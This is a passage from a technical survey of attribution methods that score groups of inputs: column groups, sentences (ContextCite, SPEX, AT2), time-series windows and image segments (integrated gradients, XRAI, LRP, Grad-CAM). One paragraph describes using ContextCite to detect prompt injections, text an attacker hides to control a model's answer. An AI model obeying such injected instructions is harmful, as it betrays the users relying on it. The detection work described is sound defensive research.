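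Another option is to divide the group's score among its columns with Owen values, as SHAP's partition explainer does for image regions. With 50 columns in five groups of ten, this takes tens of thousands of masks for one group instead of 10¹⁵. However, if the columns are near duplicates, dividing the score brings back the arbitrary split that grouping was meant to avoid.

### Which sum to use

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up the Shapley values of single columns, since the totals are generally not Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute. The number of columns can also distort the totals. If an output requires both a house's size and its location, each gets 1/2 of the credit. If the table records size in two columns and the network requires both, size gets 2/3 when the columns' values are added up, but still 1/2 when the columns are treated as one group.

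Adding up the individual attributions has two advantages, though. The attribution of column 3 stays at 1/3 however an analyst groups the other columns, and the analyst can try many groupings without running the network again. Treating a group as a single player therefore suits columns that all record one underlying thing, while adding up suits groups that are only headings for columns with separate meanings. If there are few enough columns to compute both, a large difference between the results indicates interactions among three or more columns. With conditional filling, correlation alone can cause these interactions.

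Recent methods also score groups in other ways. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting columns in patient data, averages each column's absolute SHAP values over many patients, then averages the results over the group. Opposite effects no longer cancel, but adding a column that the model ignores lowers the group's score. For example, the score of a one-column group would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The average is therefore a poor measure of a group's total contribution. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) instead computes a single score, BlockCIR, directly for a whole set of columns to avoid splitting importance among near duplicates or counting it twice. Users can supply the sets from domain knowledge or clustering.

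A group keeps every original column value, unlike a principal component. With integrated gradients, there is no need to choose between the two sums, because attributions along a fixed straight path add up to the same total however the columns are grouped.

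## Sentences, passages and stretches of time as units

Text and time series reach a model as long sequences, so the natural unit for explaining them is a run of neighbouring inputs, such as a word, sentence or document in a text, or a window of consecutive readings in a time series. Masks and surrogates work as they do for images, but hiding a unit can mean something different from hiding an image segment, and one sentence often repeats or depends on another.

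### Deleting text

Sokol and Flach point out that a program can delete words outright, unlike pixels, because text classifiers accept inputs of any length. Deletion leaves no replacement value to bias the score, and each mask gives exactly one text as long as the program records the word order. Some methods still use a placeholder. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces hidden words with a mask token, which marks the gaps but is an unfamiliar input for any model that was not trained with it.

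Deletion is a well-defined operation, but it can change meaning as well as remove information. Deleting "not" from "This is not bad" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The coefficient of "not" then reflects a comparison between two different statements.

Single words suit short texts such as reviews. Sokol and Flach note that a list of separate words loses the words' order and the information in their combinations, and that units of several adjacent words recover some of what is lost. Sentences suit longer texts, where a list of word scores would be hard to read. Whole documents suit systems that retrieve several sources before answering. Five documents have only 32 masks, so a program can compute exact Shapley values, but the result doesn't show which passage in a document mattered. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses documents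 as units in this way and states that the calculation is feasible only for a few documents.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fitted surrogates to the answers of language models. Their method estimates which sentences of the supplied text, called the context, led a model to a particular answer. A classifier already outputs a score, but a language model outputs text, so the method uses the probability of the original answer as the score:

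1. It splits the context into sentences.
2. It deletes a random subset, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2.
3. It gives the model the shortened context and the question, and computes the probability p that the model would produce the original answer word for word.
4. It converts p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, as a linear surrogate's output can.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, it fits a lasso regression of the log-odds on the masks. The coefficients are the attributions.

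A coefficient of 3 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the original answer by about 20. All masks count equally, whereas LIME weights them by closeness to the original input. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used KernelSHAP's weights instead, the top-ranked sentences had less effect on the answer, especially with few masks.

ContextCite used between 32 and 256 masks per answer. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot estimate 98 coefficients from 32 masks, but the lasso can if only a few sentences matter. The number of masks it needs grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. With 32 masks, the surrogate singled out two sentences, whose effects on the log-odds were roughly additive.

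With 32 masks, an explanation takes about 32 times as much computation as the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel. The same runs can explain every statement in the answer. The score for a single statement is its probability given the part of the answer that precedes it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about Wikipedia articles), Hotpot QA (questions that require several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Deleting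 one sentence at a time needs a model run for every sentence, and the TyDi QA articles averaged 166 sentences.

The attributions also predicted how new random deletions would rank by their effect on the answer. These predictions were less accurate on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, when the units were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

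One application is finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a text to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of successful attacks, though the two test sets for Phi-3-mini contained only 20 and 22 attacks. In one apparent miss, the top-ranked sentence in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, described a protester who had set himself on fire. That sentence was evidently the real cause of Phi-3-mini's refusal to summarise the article, since the model refused even without the attack.

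### When sentences depend on one another

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If a mask deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" appears to mean John. They suggest that other ways of removing information might avoid the problem. Larger units would also help, because a paragraph usually contains the names its pronouns refer to.

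Statements in the answer also depend on each other. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the probability of the second statement stays high even when a mask deletes the sentence with the birth year from the context, because the year still appears earlier in the answer. ContextCite may therefore fail to attribute the age to any part of the context. Scoring both statements together would link the age to the deleted sentence again.

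### Facts stated more than once

Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, and the score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either one alone does not change the score, so a method that deletes one sentence at a time gives both an attribution of zero. A linear surrogate fitted to random masks gives each 1/2, as does the Shapley value. With five copies, the surrogate gives each 1/16 and the Shapley value gives each 1/5. The pieces of a shape cut into five get the same values, even though every piece was necessary and any one copy of the sentence is enough.

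Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in long documents with charts and tables. In their test sample from the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark marks as correct. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 54% of questions in a larger sample had one.

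They then covered parts of the pages and asked four models the same questions again. When only the marked location was covered, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when every known copy of the fact was covered. So for 41% to 56% of the answers, covering one location failed to show that the answer depended on the fact. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect is large for all four.

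Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with 128 masks. When a fact had copies, the marked passage scored about a third as high as when the fact appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as that of a single passage without copies, so the attribution had been split among them.

Treating the copies as one unit would solve this, as it does for correlated columns, but a program first has to find them. Yuan and colleagues used a vision-language model to search for passages that establish the same fact. Covering the passages it found closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering every known copy. The search still missed about half of the pages with copies. Even covering every copy would show only that the answer depends on the fact, not which copy the model used.

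*MaxShapley* (2025) deals with overlapping documents by changing the score. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents is the sum of the set's best ratings for each point, so two documents that support a point equally well share the credit for it. However, a document can be rated highly for supporting an answer that the model would have given without it.

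A low deletion score can also mean that the model had already learned the fact in training. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. The model had used the passages if it repeated the false value, and its memory if it gave the original. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory.

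Deleting one passage at a time barely distinguished these claims from the others, with an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the whole context gave an average AUROC of 0.79, which Abbas and colleagues still consider too inaccurate to act on.

Changing every occurrence of a value avoids the problem of copies, but the choice of replacement affects the result here too. When Abbas and colleagues shifted dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they shifted them by 120 to 200 years. A model may be more likely to ignore a passage with an implausible date, much as an image classifier may respond to a strange fill.

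### Interactions among many sentences

A and B would also each receive an attribution of 1/2 if the model needed both sentences, for example because each contained one step of the reasoning. A linear surrogate has an R² of 2/3 in either case, so neither its coefficients nor its fit shows whether the sentences repeat the same fact or each supply half of an argument. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate on masks that were not used to fit it, which can show that the surrogate misses something but not what it misses.

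Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, adds the missing terms. It writes the score as

f(z) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^(number of visible units in T)

where T runs over all sets of units and F(T) is the weight of a set. In the example, A and B have weights of −1/4 whether one sentence is enough or both are necessary. The weight of the pair is −1/4 if one is enough and +1/4 if both are necessary, so its sign separates the two cases.

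A hundred sentences form about 75 million sets of five, too many to test one by one. SPEX relies on nearly all the sets having weights close to zero. It chooses masks so that the weights collect into a few hundred sums, many of which contain only one large weight. Shifting the masks in a fixed pattern flips the sign of such a sum in some runs but not others, and the sequence of flips identifies the set that the large weight belongs to. The pattern comes from an error-correcting code, so this works even if the scores are somewhat noisy.

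Kang and colleagues report that SPEX reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score single units. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

Another test used a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. According to SPEX, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words are typical of the original puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people, so the model may have been answering the familiar version.

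SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) matched its faithfulness with about a tenth as many runs in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important sets usually contain smaller important sets. When they dropped one unit from an important set, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time on average. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, because a tree can split on one unit and then on a second within that branch. ProxySPEX fits these trees to random masks, converts them into the weights F(T) and keeps the largest weights. About 200 were enough in their tests.

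With the same masks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso on single units, while SPEX often did no better than the lasso. For 100 units, these comparisons used roughly 1,300 to 5,300 masks, compared with ContextCite's 32. The extra masks are worthwhile when someone needs to know how sentences combine, but a short list of influential sentences requires far fewer. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces a successor, ProxySHAP, which calculates the interaction scores directly from the trees, without the conversion.

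### Cheaper approximations

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to make one-at-a-time deletion more than 300 times faster. It reuses the model's computations for the text before each deleted sentence, which saves about half the work. It also deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effect. Finally, it can use a small model from the same family, instead of the large model itself, to score the large model's answer.

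On Hotpot QA, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of deleting its sentences one by one, which suggests that paragraphs in this dataset seldom repeat a fact. But if two paragraphs state the same fact, deleting either one has little effect, and the program may discard both in the first step. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) ranks sentences by how much deleting each one shifts the model's whole probability distribution over responses. It needs no surrogate, but it also deletes one sentence at a time.

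*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that doesn't need new deletions for each answer. It uses the model's attention heads, components that weight earlier tokens when the model produces the next one. Only some heads concentrate on the text that the answer draws on, so AT2 learns a coefficient for each head from random deletions in a set of training examples. To score a sentence in a new context, it multiplies the attention the sentence receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adds up the results.

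AT2 performed about as well as methods that run a new set of text deletions for every answer, and was several times more efficient. It can also attribute an answer to sentences in the reasoning that a model writes before answering. AT2 is model-specific because it needs the attention weights, whereas ContextCite needs only the probability of a given answer.

### Windows of time

Many classifiers take a fixed number of readings, so a program usually cannot delete part of a time series. It has to choose replacement values, as with images, and decide where each segment begins and ends.

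The simplest segments are windows of equal length. Alternatively, an algorithm can look for change points, where the signal starts to behave differently. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) chooses boundaries that minimise the squared differences between each reading and its segment's mean. If a machine runs steadily and then starts to overheat, this method would place a boundary near the change, while an equal-length window might contain some of both periods. Another approach, binary segmentation, finds the most significant change point, then repeats the search on each side of it.

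Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared dividing each series into equal-length windows with using seven algorithms that set the boundaries according to the data. They tested five datasets, with 150 to 4,767 time points per series, and four classifiers, only one of them, ResNet, a deep neural network. They replaced hidden readings with either zeros or the average of the training series at the same time point.

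For most combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation nor the replacement values made much difference. Equal windows did as well as or better than most of the other algorithms and took no time to compute. Papadeas and colleagues attribute this largely to the algorithms producing similar segments. They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than how an algorithm chooses them. The results on scanned documents make that plausible, but their reported comparisons vary the algorithm, the replacement values and the test, not the number of segments.

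The main exception for segmentation was ResNet on light curves from the Kepler space telescope, where three of the algorithms produced very uneven segments. Explanations with these segments scored worse than the others when SHAP used zeros and the test replaced readings with random noise, but better when the test used the overall mean. In some cases, whether zeros or averages worked better also depended on the test. For one classifier on a dataset of hand movements, averages were better in an insertion and deletion test, while zeros were better in a test that gradually corrupts the series.

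Segments of unequal length raise another problem, because these tests rank single time points. Suppose a segment of 100 time points has an attribution of 0.5 and a segment of 10 has 0.3. If every time point gets its segment's full attribution, the test removes the long segment first. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide the attribution by the segment's length, which gives each time point 0.005 in the long segment and 0.03 in the short one. The attributions of the time points then add up to their segment's Shapley value, and test scores improved in the vast majority of cases.

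Part of this improvement comes from the test, which removes a fixed share of the readings at each step and so favors a large effect per reading. A doctor who wants to know which phase of a recording mattered most should look at the undivided attributions, 0.5 and 0.3. If all windows contain the same number of readings, dividing doesn't change the ranking.

A series can also have several channels, such as the three axes of an accelerometer. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) combines related channels and a stretch of time into one unit. In a test that varied the background data ten times for one series from each of four datasets, its attributions stayed consistently similar, while KernelSHAP's changed most. *ShapeX* (2025) instead learns characteristic shapes from training data and uses the stretches that match them as units. Such a unit can cover a whole heartbeat, which a fixed window might cut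 in two. Neither kind of unit suits a faint hum that runs through an entire recording, because every stretch contains it equally. Isolating the hum requires describing the recording in terms of frequencies.

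## Adding up pixel attributions over segments

Gradient methods assign one number to each pixel value, so a user who wants an explanation in segments has to combine those numbers afterwards. Adding up integrated gradients over each segment gives exactly what the method would have produced if the segments had been the inputs. Most other gradient methods lack this property, so a sum or average over a segment only summarizes the pixel map.

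### Integrated gradients of a segment

The gradient at the photograph itself is often uninformative. When a network is very confident, small changes to a pixel hardly affect the score, so the gradient is near zero even for pixels that matter. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over a series of pictures that fade from a baseline, such as black, into the photograph. A pixel u with value ξ_u in the photograph and ξ̄_u in the baseline gets the attribution

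IG_u = (ξ_u − ξ̄_u) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_u ( ξ̄ + t(ξ − ξ̄) ) dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. A program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. The attributions of all pixels add up to f(ξ) − f(ξ̄), the difference between the scores of the photograph and the baseline.

Now divide the photograph into M segments, and write a masked picture as the baseline plus whatever the mask keeps:

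x(z) = ξ̄ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here d_k equals ξ − ξ̄ on the pixels of segment k and zero everywhere else. If every z_k is 0 or 1, this is LIME's mapping back. The formula also works for values in between, and z_k = 0.5 shows segment k half faded. The score f(x(z)) is therefore a function of M numbers, and integrated gradients can treat those numbers as the inputs, with all zeros as the baseline. By the chain rule,

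∂f/∂z_k = Σ (ξ_u − ξ̄_u) × ∂f/∂x_u, summed over the pixels u in segment k

When all the z_k rise together from 0 to 1, x(z) passes through the same faded pictures as before. Averaging both sides over those pictures gives

IG of z_k = Σ IG_u, summed over the pixels u in segment k

A user therefore has to calculate the pixel attributions only once per photograph. After switching from SLIC to SAM, or merging two segments, the user just adds up the same attributions differently. With LIME, the user would have to score new masks and fit a new regression each time. The chain rule also applies to units that are not sets of pixels, though the sum then needs weights.

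This only works if the baseline stays fixed. LIME's default fill, the mean colour of each segment, changes with the segmentation, so reusing the calculation requires a baseline that does not depend on the segments, such as black or grey.

In the earlier three-segment example, the formula 0.1 + 0.2z_A + 0.6z_A z_B gives the score for every mask. If it also holds for faded segments, the integrated gradients are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C, the same as the Shapley values. Merging A and B gives a segment with the sum of their values, 0.8. Shapley values generally don't add up this way, because treating segments as one player removes the masks that separate them. Merging doesn't affect integrated gradients, because the straight path never includes those masks. In the example of a network that needs ten columns at once, merging nine of them lowered their joint Shapley value from 0.9 to 0.5,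 but their integrated gradients would still add up to 0.9.

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, studied such sums for credit-scoring models. A lender can record late payments as "under three months" and "over three months", or as "total" and "over three months". Both versions hold the same information and give the group the same summed integrated gradients, but in their example the sum of the columns' ordinary Shapley values went from about 1/2 to about 2/3. Integrated gradients are stable only under linear re-coding like this. Replacing a column with its ratio to another column changed a group's total from 0.58 to 0.49.

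Chen and colleagues also found a case where the total moves in the wrong direction. Their model's predicted risk rises with the columns x₁ and x₂ and falls with x₃. When x₁ went from 2 to 4, with x₂ and x₃ both at 2, the summed integrated gradients of x₁ and x₂ fell from 2.00 to 1.50. The prediction was already close to 1 and could not rise further, so all three attributions still had to add up to about 1. Because the attribution of x₃ went from −1 to −0.5, the total for x₁ and x₂ had to fall. A reader comparing the two customers would wrongly conclude that late payments counted for less in the riskier case. Chen and colleagues recommend computing Shapley values for whole groups instead. The group's Shapley value was 1.00 in both cases.

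### How closely the sums match LIME

Replacing the weights in Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models with averaged gradients turns it into the sum of integrated gradients, so the two methods agree exactly on a linear model. To test how far this agreement extends to networks, Garreau and Mardaoui explained the top class of 1,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger photographs from an ImageNet competition, using LIME's segments for both methods. They then compared the two methods' lists of segments with the highest positive scores using the Jaccard index, this time counting segments instead of area.

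| Network | Pictures | Overlap of top five | Overlap of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Random choices from 60 segments would have a top-five overlap of about 0.05. An overlap of 0.35 means that the two lists typically share two or three of their five segments, which is far more than chance, but a user who looked at the highlighted pictures would still often see different explanations. The near-perfect result comes from a network with only 35% accuracy. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the coefficients differ considerably even where the lists overlap.

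Integrated gradients took 20 steps per picture, while LIME ran the network 1,000 times. Computing a gradient usually takes only a few times more computation than a plain run, so integrated gradients still needed much less computation overall. However, it requires access to the model's gradients, and those gradients must be useful. A random forest's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients would therefore give every segment zero, while LIME would work as usual.

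The agreement weakens because the two methods evaluate the model on different images. Halfway along the straight path, every segment is at half strength, whereas in LIME's samples about half the segments are at full strength and the rest are removed. The straight path therefore never includes an image with only the dog or only the grass. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats each of the orders that a Shapley value averages over as a separate path from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients uses a single path instead. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) relates integrated gradients to the Aumann–Shapley value, a version for games with infinitely many tiny players, in which a proportion t of all the players is present at each stage.

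Suppose one network's score is z_A z_B and another's is z_A² z_B. Both score 1 when A and B are fully visible and 0 when either is hidden, so LIME and KernelSHAP give A and B equal attributions for both networks. Integrated gradients gives 1/2 each for the first network but 2/3 and 1/3 for the second, because the second responds differently to a faded A. The summed integrated gradients would be exactly the Shapley values if the score of a faded picture always equalled the average score over masks that keep each segment with probability t, but nothing in a deep network's training makes this equality likely.

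Neither set of pictures is obviously better. A uniformly darkened photograph may look more natural than one with half its segments missing. But a network may recognise a dog even in a very dark picture, in which case most of the attribution comes from gradients in pictures that nobody would submit. Garreau and Mardaoui did not test whether the summed gradients explain the networks as well as LIME does.

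### XRAI

The derivation assumes that someone has already chosen the segments. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, used the pixel attributions to choose among many overlapping ones:

1. XRAI segments the photograph six times with Felzenszwalb's method, at scales from 50 to 1,200, and ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels. It widens the others by 5 pixels so that they include the edges of objects.
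2. It computes integrated gradients once from a black baseline and once from a white one. With only a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero. In one photograph of a black beetle, the bright background got the credit instead.
3. Starting from an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per pixel, until the mask covers the whole picture or no segments remain.

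XRAI ranks segments by the order in which they join the mask. Because it divides attribution by area, a small segment with concentrated attribution can rank above a larger one that contributes more in total. This helps show where the evidence is concentrated, but the undivided sum is better for measuring how much a whole region, such as the sky, contributed.

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that regions are more reliable than pixels. They built artificial functions of two pixels, with a sharp peak where both had the right value. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels an attribution of zero, although changing either would have destroyed the peak. The two attributions always added up to the full difference in output from the baseline. But those two pixels were the entire input, which weakens the argument. By the chain rule, a segment behaves like a single input, so integrated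 gradients can split credit between two segments as arbitrarily as between two pixels. A larger region helps only if it contains all the pixels that the network uses in combination.

To test XRAI, the researchers blurred each photograph, sharpened the most important parts first, and recorded how much of the original probability returned as the compressed file grew. On ResNet-50, the area under this curve was 0.749 for XRAI, 0.575 for integrated gradients, the pixel map XRAI starts from, and 0.760 for Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. On Inception, the figures were 0.720, 0.601 and 0.703. Adding up over regions therefore improved integrated gradients considerably, but only to about the level of Grad-CAM. Part of the improvement probably comes from the test, since scattered sharp pixels take more space in a compressed file than a connected region.

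XRAI had a clearer lead in outlining objects, with an AUC of 0.836 compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM. It also came first in Aksoy (2025), *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, which used 500 pictures of skin lesions and a ResNet-18 that detects melanoma. The study averaged each map's overlap with the lesion's outline over many cut-offs, giving a maximum possible score of 0.9. XRAI scored 0.184, LIME 0.141, Grad-CAM 0.115 and plain integrated gradients 0.061. However, LIME was slightly ahead of XRAI at the highest of the three cut-offs that Aksoy reports separately. All the scores are low, and they don't show which map describes the network best. The network missed 40% of the melanomas, so it may well have relied on something other than the lesion.

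### SWAG and the sign of the gradient

*SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues) uses a simpler calculation that needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. It computes guided gradients, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass. It takes the largest absolute value over the three colours at each pixel, then averages these values within each of about 300 SLIC segments. A high average means that the score is sensitive to the segment, but because the signs are gone, it doesn't show whether the segment supports or opposes the class. The segment values do not add up to the score or to any difference in scores.

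Hartley and colleagues also used the gradients to draw the segments. One version of SWAG adds the gradient to the colours and positions that SLIC clusters, and another uses the gradient in place of the colours, so that boundaries fall between areas of high and low sensitivity. The table gives ImageNet results for the ordinary segments and for those drawn with gradients instead of colours. In the deletion test, which here blackens pixels, a lower score is better.

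| Method | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Seconds per picture, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG, ordinary segments | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, segments from gradients | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 | 4.76 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 | 30.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.03 |

XRAI needs far fewer runs of the network than LIME but is still slower, presumably because it segments each picture six times and then searches through the overlapping segments.

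The deletion test favours small units. SWAG's score improved as the number of segments rose, and guided gradients without any segments scored best, at 0.051 and 0.074. Part of SWAG's lead may therefore come from having 300 segments, several times as many as LIME's quickshift usually makes. The gradient-based segments are a more convincing improvement. When LIME used 50 SLIC segments, drawing them from gradients instead of colours lowered its deletion score from 0.107 to 0.082 on VGG16 and from 0.126 to 0.099 on ResNet-50. This supports the suspicion that visible outlines aren't always the divisions that affect a network's decision.

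A test with retraining gave a different ranking. The researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels from every picture in a dataset and trained a new network on what was left. On pictures of dog breeds, all three versions of SWAG did better than LIME and Grad-CAM, but guided gradients on single pixels did worse than removing pixels from the centre of the picture outwards. This doesn't contradict the deletion result, because retraining and masking measure different things.

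SWAG also depends on guided gradients. With ordinary gradients in the same segments, its deletion score on ResNet-50 worsened from 0.119 to 0.190. An edge filter that doesn't use the network scored 0.188.

In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) tested whether pixel attributions should keep their signs. Their ResNet-50 detected whether a lung scan used a contrast agent. As in the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), they masked pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first, but their score was the gap in accuracy between the two, multiplied by ten. Integrated gradients scored 0.0 with signed values and 4.2 with absolute values. Pixels with negative attributions evidently carried evidence for the correct answer.

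That result shows a risk in adding up signed attributions, because positive and negative pixels can cancel and leave an important segment with a total near zero. But the test doesn't show that the signs are wrong. It set pixels to 0 in scans with contrast agent and to 1 in the others, while integrated gradients used a black baseline for all scans, so the test and the method measured different changes in the scans without contrast agent. Absolute values also have a drawback, since their sum no longer equals the segment's integrated gradient. Brocki and colleagues point out that XRAI's region step accepts any pixel map, which makes it easy to compare signed and absolute values on the same segments.

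Methods that search directly for important regions do better on deletion and insertion tests than any of these, according to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). Its method, TRACE, searches for the best mask with a fixed number of regions by sampling masks, keeping the most successful ones and sampling new masks that resemble them. TRACE scored highest on these tests on ImageNet with three networks. Selecting masks by their effect on the score gives a method an advantage in tests that measure the same effect, but it requires more computation than computing gradients.

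### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a different way to get from a score to pixels. The method, LRP for short, starts with the score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

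R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ] × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, a_i is the output of neuron i in the layer below, and w_ij is the weight of the connection between them. If neuron j has a relevance of 0.6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 0.4 and 0.2. No relevance is lost, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the prediction score, as *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) explains.

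When contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, the relevance values passed back can become very large. If the contributions are 2 and −1.9, the neuron passes back 12 and −11.4, which still add up to 0.6 but outweigh everything else. A small stabilising term keeps the denominator away from zero, but if the program adds it only there, each layer loses a little relevance and the total is no longer exact. Some layers need their own rules. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several values, sends all its relevance to the neuron that had that value. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) extends the rules to ResNets, where shortcuts between layers let relevance flow back along more than one path.

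Conservation makes it meaningful to add up attributions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) adds up relevance over the three colour values to get one number per pixel, and a user can then add up the pixels in each segment. The segment totals sum to the score itself, whereas with integrated gradients they sum to the difference between the score and its value at a baseline.

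Brain researchers add up the attributions of voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan, over anatomical regions. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* uses a segmentation program to divide LRP maps into such regions and aggregates the relevance within each. The researchers chose LRP partly because it needs no baseline image. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* describes earlier work on a network that estimates age from brain scans. Only a fraction of the total relevance fell on white matter hyperintensities, a common sign of disease in the brain's small vessels, so these could explain only part of the network's accurate estimates.

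An explanation can conserve relevance and still be wrong. For example, a rule that assigned the whole score to the top-left pixel would conserve relevance perfectly. LRP has several rules that differ in how they treat negative contributions, and each can give a region a different total. Integrated gradients also requires choosing a baseline, but the segment's total is then defined independently of how the network is wired.

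For networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) without bias terms, one version of LRP gives the same attributions as integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline, and therefore the same sums over segments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this version of LRP amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient in such networks. Integrated gradients does the same, because halving all the inputs halves the score, so the gradient stays constant along the straight path from the baseline. In most real networks, which have bias terms, the sums differ.

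### Grad-CAM's fixed grid

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each a small grid that shows where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer and calculates

α_k = average over the grid of ∂y/∂A_k

L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

where y is the score of the class, A_k is feature map k, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The program then enlarges the grid L to the size of the photograph.

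The layer therefore determines the smallest unit of the explanation. Hartley and colleagues note that the grid is 14 × 14 for VGG16 and 7 × 7 for ResNet-50. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each ResNet-50 cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels. A user can average the enlarged map over finer segments, but two segments within one cell will get almost the same value. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its feature maps represent simpler patterns, and the user can choose only among the resolutions of the network's layers. With LIME, the user can set the number of segments. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which uses both methods, allows SLIC up to 150 segments per picture.

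Grad-CAM's coarse grid matters most for small objects. In Aksoy's study, Grad-CAM scored 0.171 on large lesions, close to LIME's 0.194, but only 0.046 on small ones, where XRAI scored 0.106. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that Grad-CAM tended to highlight the area between two birds or two snails in the same photograph. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compared 15 attribution methods and found that Grad-CAM and related methods consistently produced compact regions across datasets, while integrated gradients gave more scattered maps. A compact region in a Grad-CAM map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on compact regions.

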